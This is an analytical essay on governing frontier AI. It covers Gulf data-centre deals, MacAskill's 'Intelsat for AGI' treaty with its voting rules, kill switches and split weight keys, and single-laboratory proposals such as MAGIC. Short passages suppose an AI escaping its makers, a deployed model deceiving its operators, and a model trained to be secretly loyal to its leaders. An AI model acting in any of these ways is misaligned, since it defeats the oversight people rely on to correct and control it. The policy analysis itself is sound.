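One argument for the deals is speed. The Carnegie model ranked the UAE first of ten countries for the value of a new data centre, just ahead of the United States. The model's estimate is that Emirati sites take about 22 months, and Stargate UAE's progress so far supports this. If its first buildings open in December 2026, they will have taken 19 months from the announcement, despite a war. In the United States, according to The National, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections,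 though many will never be built.

As with any allied site, this speed adds to the coalition's compute only while electricity is scarcer than chips. Otherwise, the campus uses chips that would have gone to American sites. BIS says its rule will not compromise construction in the United States, but it set no export limit to ensure this.

The second benefit is capital. The UAE's ambassador in Washington put his country's commitments at $1.4 trillion over the next decade (quoted in Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). That would be $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, so signed investments are a safer measure. Core42, for example, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. Gulf money has also gone directly to frontier developers, which can spend it on chips and data centres wherever they are cheapest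 to run.

Supporters also argue that American chips keep Chinese ones out. Huawei tried to sell AI chips to the UAE, according to ServerNews, and a government that had built its public services on Chinese systems would be hard to win back. The ambassador said of American technology, "We are not hedging." G42 has sold its interests in Huawei, though Park notes that other Emirati state funds still invest in China.

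How much the United States gains by keeping the Gulf from turning to China for chips depends on what China could have offered. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and smugglers may have supplied a third of that. In 2025 it could hardly have spared enough good chips to fill a gigawatt site abroad, though this benefit will grow if Chinese production does. For now, the clearer gain for the United States is that it can make further chip exports conditional on the UAE's conduct, provided Washington is willing to refuse them.

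### Theft, pressure and attack

Critics worry first about the model weights. Jesse Marks, who runs an advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. He was discussing "digital embassies", in which a state keeps its own servers on foreign soil under its own laws. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. Marks called it "a big ask" for a country to host sensitive work it cannot see. American developers are asking much the same of the UAE, with model weights that are far more valuable than the data in a digital embassy.

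Encryption, American staff and tamper-resistant hardware would make model weights harder to steal. Developers can also keep their newest models at home and run only released ones in the Gulf, which limits the loss from a theft but makes the campus less useful. Thieves may attack American sites too, but an American company can normally count on the local police there, whereas in Abu Dhabi the state that provides the police might itself want the weights.

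A host could also seize the hardware, or threaten to. Seizure looks unlikely while the UAE relies on American forces for protection against Iran. It would also end the supply of new chips and model updates, so the seized machines would soon be out of date. Pressure short of seizure is more plausible. If the full campus were built by 2030, it would account for at most 5% of the more than 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects the world's AI data centres to draw, but few American companies would find it easy to replace that much capacity quickly. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes "a genuine lock-in effect" between these companies and the Gulf. He offers it as a reason to expect the partnership to last, but it would also make Washington slower to punish a breach.

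An Abu Dhabi company paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals. No public evidence shows that it did, and the military cooperation that BIS cited is another possible explanation. Even so, the suspicion could lead a future Congress to treat the whole arrangement as a favour and try to undo it.

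The danger of attack is no longer hypothetical, and the American presence seems to increase it, because the companies whose staff would guard the weights also give Iran a reason to target the building. Soliman replies that Ukraine has kept its computing infrastructure running under attack. If a site were destroyed, a developer with copies of its model elsewhere would still have the model but would lose the chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts alone at $7.6 billion.

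### Authoritarian hosts

The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties, and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. OpenAI nevertheless made the UAE the first partner in a programme it describes as "rooted in democratic values". Phillips-Robins and colleagues face the same tension, because they propose a network of democracies but their model gives the highest value to a site in the UAE.

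One worry is surveillance. Cameras and intercepted messages produce far more material than human analysts can review, and a government with enough compute could have AI examine all of it. A more distant but more serious worry is that AI could do much of the work of officials, police officers and soldiers. Even an absolute ruler is restrained by the possibility that these people will refuse orders, and with AI he would need fewer people's consent. Chips last for years, so a government could import them for harmless purposes and later use them for more capable models.

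Defenders of the deals can reply that hosting a data centre gives a ruler no authority over frontier development. American operators can refuse abusive customers, and the American government can watch a partner more closely than a country it has shut out. If the United States refused the deals, Gulf rulers would not be deprived of AI, because they could still run models that anyone can download.

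These replies are fairly persuasive for capacity that American companies operate, but much weaker for the chips that the July rule lets Emirati agencies and the armed forces import without a licence. A cloud company can close a customer's account when it finds abuse, but it can't stop a government from misusing a downloaded model on its own machines. A safer deal would provide the same amount of computing through American operators, with published limits on its use, and still require licences for direct government purchases.

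An authoritarian partner would matter more in a joint development project. In MacAskill and Hadshar's simplified model, requiring four democratic leaders to agree cuts the risk of an attempted autocracy to 0.16%. If one of the four is certain to have authoritarian impulses, the risk rises fivefold to 0.8% (0.2³), which is still small because the other three can refuse. The Gulf deals include no such joint veto. Their main safeguard is the American government's willingness to withhold chips and models, and since the July rule, many deliveries that previously needed its approval can go ahead unless it acts to stop them.

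## How would a US-led joint project to build AGI be governed?

The Gulf deals leave decisions about frontier models to American companies and the American government. A joint development project would put some of those decisions under a treaty and give the partner countries votes. The most detailed plan for such a project is the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

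MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress that he doesn't expect to develop further, and he is sure many of its specifics are wrong. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, presents the idea mainly as a safer alternative to a US-only project. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI safe. The draft is still useful because it is precise enough for anyone to work through its voting rules and see who would win.

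### How Intelsat shared control

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global system of communications satellites, as MacAskill and Hadshar recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The American government wanted to reach developing countries and win influence there, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries.

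In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with other countries to set up a satellite communications system, later called Intelsat. Telecommunications companies held half of COMSAT's shares and the public held the rest, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Intelsat had eleven original members, according to COMSAT (1978). The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

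The negotiators reached agreement quickly, partly because they kept the group small and put off the hardest questions. The United States avoided the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, so the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Because everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, the Europeans accepted American control for the time being in return for a promise to negotiate a permanent treaty later.

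Each member had a quota, based on estimates of telephone traffic, that set its payments, ownership and votes. The treaty text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gives the United States 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1%, but the listed quotas add up to 100% only if it is 61.0%. Of the expected $200 million cost, the United States owed $122 million and Britain $16.8 million.

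Ordinary matters required a simple majority, so the United States could win those votes alone as long as enough other members attended. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. The other members together held 39 points, so they could never pass such a decision without the United States. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5, so the United States also needed some European votes. On some of these matters, the required margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

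New members could receive a combined quota of up to 17 points, which reduced the existing members' quotas in proportion. That could lower the American share from 61% to 50.6% (61 × 0.83), still a majority. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they all knew how a vote would end. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system, but it needed the other members' approval for any contract above $500,000.

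The permanent treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force in February 1973 and took away much of this control. Every country had one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. A board of about twenty governors ran the system with weighted votes, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their shares. The United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but on a board of twenty, seventeen governors could outvote it, so it needed three others to block a decision. COMSAT's management contract ended six years after the treaty took effect.

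Intelsat also lost its monopoly. From 1965, an American directive had prohibited the launch of rival communications satellites in the United States, a strong barrier while Western Europe had no launcher of its own. Under the 1973 treaty, members who wanted a separate system only had to consult Intelsat, and its findings were recommendations. National and regional systems followed, then fibre-optic cables. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

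### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

The United States gave up control of Intelsat after making the early choices it cared about most. Its allies could safely wait because their bargaining position was improving. If AGI led to an intelligence explosion, the allies' position in an AGI project might get worse every month. MacAskill's draft treaty would still postpone the permanent arrangements until up to five years after the project builds AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the allies may have nothing left that the United States needs. They would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI, while the United States still needs their chipmaking machines.

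Intelsat's satellites were also useless without ground stations in other countries, which those countries had to build or at least permit. This gave every member some control over its part of the system for as long as the system ran. But an AGI could do research and design weapons using only data centres in one country.

Military use is also a harder problem for an AGI project than it was for Intelsat. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems and left Intelsat to its commercial work, but the same AGI could plan a cyberattack and run a telephone company. A reader commenting on an online summary of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading. Intelsat's members were willing to own a system jointly without receiving its most sensitive technology. The 1964 agreement let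 them use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, except those concerning launchers, which are closely related to long-range missiles. The reply to the reader overlooked this exception and said that Intelsat had shared all its technical information, whereas an AGI project could share only encrypted pieces of the weights.

Governments knew far more about satellites in 1964 than they know about frontier AI now. The American government had developed much of the early technology and controlled all the country's launchers, while private companies build today's leading AI models and own most of the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) draws the same contrast, and cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Governments could therefore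 offer companies protection against theft in return for some control.

The allies have an advantage that the Europeans lacked in the 1960s, when they considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology. Today the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC for making the chips. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this dependence to get the allies better terms, though it could also slow the talks.

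### What the members would own and build

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the chip-supply countries: the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", and might get a discount in exchange for chip factories.

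| Holder | Equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Only for countries |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill says that on current trends the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the project cost $1 trillion, the United States would invest $520 billion and the other founders a combined $150 billion, an average of about $19 billion each. He doesn't explain who would pay for the 10% that goes to countries in good standing.

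The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, but it would own the resulting models. Its training runs are meant to be large enough to put it so far ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Runs that large would also bring AGI closer, which MacAskill says he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over the process. People disagree about whether one dominant project is safer than several competing ones.

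Members would have to get permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (basic calculations over the whole training run) and let inspectors check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The limit is roughly 50 times outside estimates of the calculations used to train GPT-4, but many sites could reach it. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training usually achieves around 40% of that. At that rate, Stargate UAE's first two buildings, which are expected to have the computing power of 253,000 H100s, would reach the limit in less than four months. As training methods improve, equally capable models will need fewer calculations, so the project would probably have to lower the limit over time.

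Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, a much more even split than today's. But on the Carnegie model's estimates, a new data centre takes 10 to 18 months longer in Britain, South Korea or Germany than in the United States. Waiting for the foreign half before starting the largest runs could put the project a year or more behind its competitors, while starting without it would leave most of the machines in the United States during the years that matter most.

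### Who would win a vote?

With 52% of the equity, the United States would win every ordinary vote alone, whatever the other members did.

Under the main text of the proposal, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. The United States would therefore need the consent of five other founders, and any four could block a decision. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could do so, but only if all four withheld consent. The United States could block any major decision by itself, because the others could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

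The two-thirds test is a second but weak constraint on the United States, because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% on offer, only 77% of the equity could vote, and the United States' 52% would make up 67.5% of that, enough to pass the test alone. The US share of the vote also depends on whether the 10% held by countries in good standing can vote. It probably can't, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive.

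| Who buys the 23%? | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other governments | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| Other governments | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

If countries in good standing had no votes, the United States could pass the test alone until other governments had bought more than 11 of the 23 points. It would also have its largest share of the votes at the beginning, before anyone had bought the equity on offer. That is when the members would choose the company to build the AI and set the AI's values.

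The table counts only equity that carries votes, which is the natural reading of "vote share". Suppose the rule instead required two-thirds of all equity. The companies' 23% and the other 10% cannot vote, so only the founders' 67% would count towards the threshold, and any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. The final treaty would have to define the term explicitly, because it could mean either control by one country or something close to unanimity.

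The consent of six founders is therefore the only rule that reliably limits the United States, and the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out, requiring only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. This may be an oversight in a rough draft, but if companies bought enough of the equity, the United States could decide alone when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whom to exclude from membership and how to enforce the rules. Treaty amendments also count as major decisions, so the United States could remove the other members' remaining rights.

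Intelsat had better protection on both points. No member could meet the 12.5-point rule alone, however large its share, because the rule required votes from other members. The agreement printed by Her Majesty's Stationery Office also required two-thirds of the signatories, each counted equally, to approve changes to the members' operating terms. An AGI treaty could copy both rules with very little redrafting.

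Even with the founders' consent restored, the list of major decisions omits changing the 10²⁷ limit and permitting a run above it. If those counted as ordinary decisions, the United States could let an American company train a large model outside the project but refuse to let a Japanese company do the same. The list also omits using a model inside the project for AI research, though it includes deploying one. Such use could start an intelligence explosion months before any release. The safety policy for development, which members would agree by a two-thirds vote, could cover internal use, but the allies would be safer if the treaty covered it directly.

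### Shutdown switches

Votes don't help much if the country hosting the data centres ignores the results. MacAskill wants the leaders of all nine founding countries to have access to "kill switches" that can shut down the data centres, to deter the United States from seizing the project once AGI is built.

He doesn't specify whether one leader could use the switch alone. If one could, the project would depend on nine governments never panicking, being hacked or giving in to blackmail. If each independently had a 1% chance per year of causing a mistaken or malicious shutdown, the project's annual risk would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or nearly 9%. Requiring several leaders to act together would make accidents much rarer, but would give a government seizing the project more time to finish.

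The shutdown switch also has to work against whoever controls the building, since a government planning a seizure could first send in engineers to disconnect it. A better design would use chips that stop unless they regularly receive a new authorisation from the members, so that cutting the connection would shut them down. With physical access and enough time, the host might still find a way around this, and most of the chips would be American designs.

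MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept shared switches. The newsletter version gives a milder alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. If each country's chips were on its own territory, the eight allies could destroy half of the project's compute. At the recent growth rate of the world's AI compute, the United States would need about seven months to double what it had left. That would be a serious loss in an ordinary commercial race, but after AGI the United States might be able to continue with the remaining half, and the allies would have destroyed their own best means of catching up.

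### Splitting the weights

The plan's other physical safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, so that six of the nine must agree to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using a cryptographic method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. Because the weights of a large model fill terabytes, the project could encrypt them in the usual way and split only the short key.

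For example, suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Each person gets a different point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the points could be (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can use their points to work out the line and find the 7. One person can't, because a line through a single one of these points could cross the vertical axis at any value.

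For six people out of nine, the project would use a curve with six unknown numbers:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key and the other five numbers are random. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Six founders can solve for all six unknowns, but five can't narrow down s at all. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true. A thief would have to steal shares from six governments, and the founders could still recover the key if three shares were lost.

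However, a chip can't run a large model at a practical speed while the weights stay encrypted. Somebody has to decrypt them first, which puts a readable copy in the machines' memory. If six founders unlock a model for a day's work, whoever controls the data centre has a day to copy it. The founders can later refuse to unlock the model again, but that won't affect any copy already made.

Training is a bigger problem, because it creates new weights every few seconds and they must stay unencrypted throughout for the machines to use them. A newly trained model is unprotected until someone encrypts it and destroys the other copies. The project's most capable and least understood system would therefore be least protected just after training, possibly in an American building staffed by an American contractor.

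Special hardware could narrow the gap by decrypting the weights only inside approved chips running approved software. The allies would then have to trust the company that designed the chips, and would need their own inspectors on site. Splitting the weights protects stored copies well, and would stop a new American president from quietly reopening a model that the members had agreed to put away. But it gives little protection against a host already running the model.

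Under the six-of-nine rule, the six need not include the United States. Six allies who held the encrypted file could therefore unlock the project's best model against American wishes and run it on the compute in their own countries. The United States can block every major decision in the votes, and its negotiators would presumably demand a matching veto over the key. Engineers could provide this by adding a second layer of encryption that only the United States can open.

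### Why would anyone join?

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to join. Partners would share the cost and supply researchers, who might otherwise be uneasy about helping one country dominate the rest. Some American researchers might also prefer an international project to a purely national one. Members could promise to supply advanced chips to the project first and not to supply its rivals. The additional checks would make it harder for one person to seize power.

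Sharing the cost is the easiest of these reasons to test. The eight other founders would contribute $150 billion to a $1 trillion project. Anthropic raised a fifth as much in its February 2026 funding round, and private investors don't ask for switches or keys. The United States would also give up almost half of the profits, which might be the largest in history, in return for the outside money. The supply of chips is a stronger reason, since money can't quickly replace ASML's machines. But the most important chipmaker is in Taiwan, which would not be a founder.

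MacAskill also lists threats that the allies could make. They could withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival on the model of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. A few might threaten cyberattacks or war. He concedes that many of these threats are far from likely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little.

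Intelsat offers little support for the threats. The United States chose to share satellites before its allies had put any real pressure on it, because sharing served its Cold War aims. How much the allies are asking for depends on which version of the plan they want. Under the draft treaty, Washington could end up making every decision alone, which it could easily accept. Requiring the consent of six founders, allowing foreign shutdown switches and letting the allies hold a key would be large concessions from a country that is already ahead. MacAskill thinks American leaders would make such concessions more readily if they expected an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one. Expecting one could also make them less willing to share and more tempted to leave later.

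He argues that the other countries' alternative is an American project in which they have no say, and at worst a complete loss of power. Founders would get a share of the profits, the right to buy advanced chips and some influence. Countries in good standing would also receive equity, access to some models and a promise that the members won't use AI against their sovereignty, all without paying. A founder's $19 billion therefore mainly buys a part in the major decisions, which could be worth almost nothing if the treaty doesn't require the founders' consent.

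MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies should agree on terms among themselves before approaching the United States, much as the Europeans did in 1963 and 1964. The group could insist that major decisions, and above all amendments, require the founders' consent. Washington would give up fairly little by agreeing, since it would keep its majority on ordinary matters and its veto on the rest. The switches and keys would be harder to win, and the allies might have to offer guaranteed supplies of chipmaking machines in return.

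## Would one international laboratory be safer than several competing ones?

MacAskill's proposed treaty would require members to stop training frontier models outside the joint project. In Forethought's account of the plan, he expects most of the benefit to come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits that keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. These two features conflict, because a laboratory without rivals has more time to be careful but also more power to abuse.

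### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. They argue that testing a finished model comes too late, since dangerous abilities may emerge during training. They think someone must therefore monitor the training and be ready to stop it, which requires bringing all such work into one facility.

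Member countries would enforce the monopoly with a moratorium on training runs above a set amount of computing outside the laboratory. They would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs and would check one another's compliance. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and withhold chips, designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal.

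The plan has four design features:

- Exclusivity. MAGIC alone could exceed the computing limit, and members would lower the limit as better training methods made less computing go further.
- A focus on safety. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that they can understand and keep within limits. Only after matching existing models with provably safe ones would they slowly build more capable ones.
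- Security. The most sensitive machines would have no connection to the internet. Staff would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaks.
- Collective support. A treaty would open membership to all countries and share the benefits among them. The first products would be scientific results, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more member.

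Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. There is little empirical evidence so far for safer designs. A method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could also make the largest models far more capable if it leaked, so MAGIC would have to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with members. Openness to all countries also conflicts with secrecy, so they propose letting every country join the moratorium but admitting few people to the most advanced research.

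"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): A Proposal for International Coordination on AI" leaves out whether governments would agree to ban advanced AI development outside MAGIC, and what laws would make the ban work. It suggests only that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national moratoria and build a treaty on them. This is a large omission because the safety case for MAGIC depends on the ban. Enforcement through cloud companies would also miss developers that train on their own machines, as Google and xAI do, because they have no outside provider to refuse them.

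The historical examples are only partly reassuring. Countries did phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but substitutes were available and no country gained a military advantage by cheating. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak under strict secrecy, but one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

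### How "CERN for AI" differs

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to CERN in July 2024 when she proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources in a similar way.

*Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed plan for a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could be early partners, and the first three years would cost €30–35 billion. Outside universities and companies would carry out some of the research programmes, while in-house teams would do the work that needs closer security. A board of member countries would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert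 boards. Private companies would help pay for the work and bring its results to market.

A CERN for AI would pool research without stopping anyone else from building frontier models. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that it wouldn't by itself remove competing companies or the incentive for powerful countries to run their own projects. He also doubts that any version feasible today would be big enough to take a commanding lead. The budget is close to what Anthropic alone raised in its February 2026 funding round, which supports his doubt. Even if the laboratory did reach the frontier, it would be one more competitor there, so its contribution to safety would have to come from the research it shared.

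The EU has announced a scheme called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if it is well designed. The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives are far too small and calls for a pan-European research centre.

### Why a monopoly might be safer

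One argument for a single laboratory is that it would reduce the pressure to race. A developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may fall a month behind a rival. If all the developers belonged to one project, the delay would matter much less.

A merged project would also have a larger lead over anyone left outside. If three equal laboratories pooled their machines, the merged project would have three times the compute of any one of them. A fourth laboratory of the same size, growing its compute at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, would need about 11 months to reach that amount.

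The project could then use its lead to pause. The best time to do so is probably when AI systems are becoming good enough to automate AI research, because safety researchers could study the dangerous systems directly instead of guessing what they will be like. MacAskill believes a project would benefit greatly from being able to stop for just a few months, which is partly why his plan accepts faster development early on.

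A single project has fewer sites to protect from theft. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 10% risk per year of having their model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single laboratory with the same defences would have a 10% risk, and it could probably afford better security.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) shows that each of these steps is weaker than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race one another, and regulation can slow down separate companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. One big project would also attract more determined thieves. In the example above, the single project loses its advantage if the extra attacks raise its risk of theft from 10% to 41%.

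China is the largest uncertainty in that analysis. If the United States merged its laboratories, China might do the same, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would then find it hard to order a pause. In 2024, Forethought thought that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it was very unsure.

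MAGIC would avoid the race with China if China joined. A worldwide monopoly would therefore be better than a Western one at preventing a race, but nobody outside it would be able to match it.

### What rivals are good for

Competing laboratories employ people who can recognise misconduct in a rival's AI project and have reasons to expose it. Without such rivals, the leaders of a single project could more easily keep the best systems for themselves, or train a model to be secretly loyal to them. A monopolist would also have little need to sell its best models widely or cheaply. A treaty could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But somebody would have to be able to enforce those terms, because the project would not lose customers to a competitor if it ignored them.

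A single laboratory also concentrates the risk of mistakes in one place. Whether that is more dangerous than having several laboratories depends on what happens after one loses control of an AI. If a single escaped system could overpower everyone, each additional laboratory adds another chance of disaster, and a monopoly is safer. If other laboratories' systems could contain it, having several provides some protection. Nobody has good evidence about which would happen, and people's views on monopoly often depend on which they expect.

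Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, with some loss of security and control. This looks like a good trade, because a lone laboratory that chose the wrong safety method might have nobody to point out the mistake.

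An international body would also decide slowly. That may help when the aim is to hold back a training run, but it is dangerous when researchers discover that a model in use is deceiving its operators and the members need a week to call a meeting. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders have to rely on their own judgement because regulations take too long to write. A joint project would need someone with standing authority to stop a system immediately, and a rule that only the members together could restart it.

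### Can an exempt laboratory be any safer?

Some people who want a limit on training runs reject MAGIC's exemption from it. They argue that a limit is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an AI that escapes its makers is just as dangerous when the makers are an international organisation. They also think there is no good level at which to set the limit. If it is low enough to be certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that danger is possible, MAGIC should not exceed it either. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that reserves the forbidden technology for a chosen group.

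The plan partly addresses this concern. MAGIC would first try to reproduce existing abilities in safer designs, and if it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for new breakthroughs. It could wait because it would have no competitors, whereas companies in a race could not do so for long, even if their staff were equally careful.

This reply addresses the risk that researchers would rush, but not the risk that they wouldn't know how to make AI safe. MAGIC's promise to stop depends on a reliable test of safety, and no accepted proof of safety exists for today's large models. Its scientists would be judging their own work while its members expected cures and profits, and the treaty would forbid outside researchers from repeating the experiments. A separate body with full access and no stake in the results would make the promise more believable. Someone who thinks that careful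 researchers would still fail should prefer a complete ban, which would need nearly the same chip controls and inspections.

### The first project as a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar explain how a laboratory might come to govern the world without anyone planning it. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would have the final say and could later change the AI's principles. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. Other governments would regain power only if the project chose to return it.

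The argument assumes that the builders can make AGI obey them and that the intelligence explosion is large enough to give one project a decisive strategic advantage. If both assumptions held, the project's voting rules would function as a constitution for the world, and corporate shareholder agreements would be a poor model for them.

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments to lead the project because a private company's AI might answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. They prefer several governments to one as a safeguard against an authoritarian leader. They also prefer democracies to a worldwide electorate, because the United States would be very unlikely to give every country an equal say, and trying to make it do so could end with the United States building AGI alone.

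They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. The survey asked about government at home, so it is weak evidence of how those countries' representatives would vote in a joint project.

One provocative argument for a coalition compares orders of magnitude. Moving from one ruler to a coalition of a hundred million people multiplies the number of people with a say by 10⁸, while extending it from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies that number by only about ten. If the aim is a range of moral views among those in charge, the first step matters far more. But the calculation does not account for fairness to the seven billion or more people left out, and members of a coalition of rich democracies might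 all hold the same views on the questions that matter most to those people.

Under the proposal, the first arrangement would be temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate, because nobody knows how to design a world government. Countries would have fixed and unequal shares of the vote. Shares based on population would reward whichever country could create the most citizens, which might one day include digital ones. Outsiders would get benefits and guarantees like those in MacAskill's treaty, to give them less reason to steal the model weights or attack the data centres.

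The weak point is the promise to renegotiate, because a board that had become a world government would have no superior to hold it to a deadline. It would be safer to make the board's authority lapse automatically, for example by training the AI to refuse its orders after a fixed date unless the members had renewed its mandate. That would require more confidence that the AI would obey rules than anyone has now.

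A reader commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's note objects that voters in different democracies often divide along the same lines, so a coalition could behave like one electorate and fail all at once. Another points out that democratic governments have never had the chance to seize so large a prize so quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar say their scenario only makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be. Government leadership could still be a mistake overall if officials handled dangerous AI less competently than companies.

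### Joint, national, private or UN-led

Forethought compares a joint project of democracies with three alternatives.

| Compared with | What a joint project might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project of the US government alone | Constrain each country's power, gain legitimacy, share benefits formally, build a larger lead | Decide more slowly and leak more secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Reduce racing through a monopoly, protect the weights with government help | Concentrate power and reduce innovation |
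| A project led by the United Nations | Get started at all, concede less to authoritarian states, avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Lack legitimacy and leave out China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the joint project. His main worries are that it would be new, that it could make bad decisions or become bureaucratic, and that it would concentrate power in a way that well-regulated companies would not. He is more favourable than Forethought was in 2024, but Forethought was considering any merger of the Western projects, most likely under American control, while MacAskill is considering the best design he could think of. If the checks on the United States failed, or were never included in the treaty, the joint project would pose the same danger as an American one while looking more legitimate.

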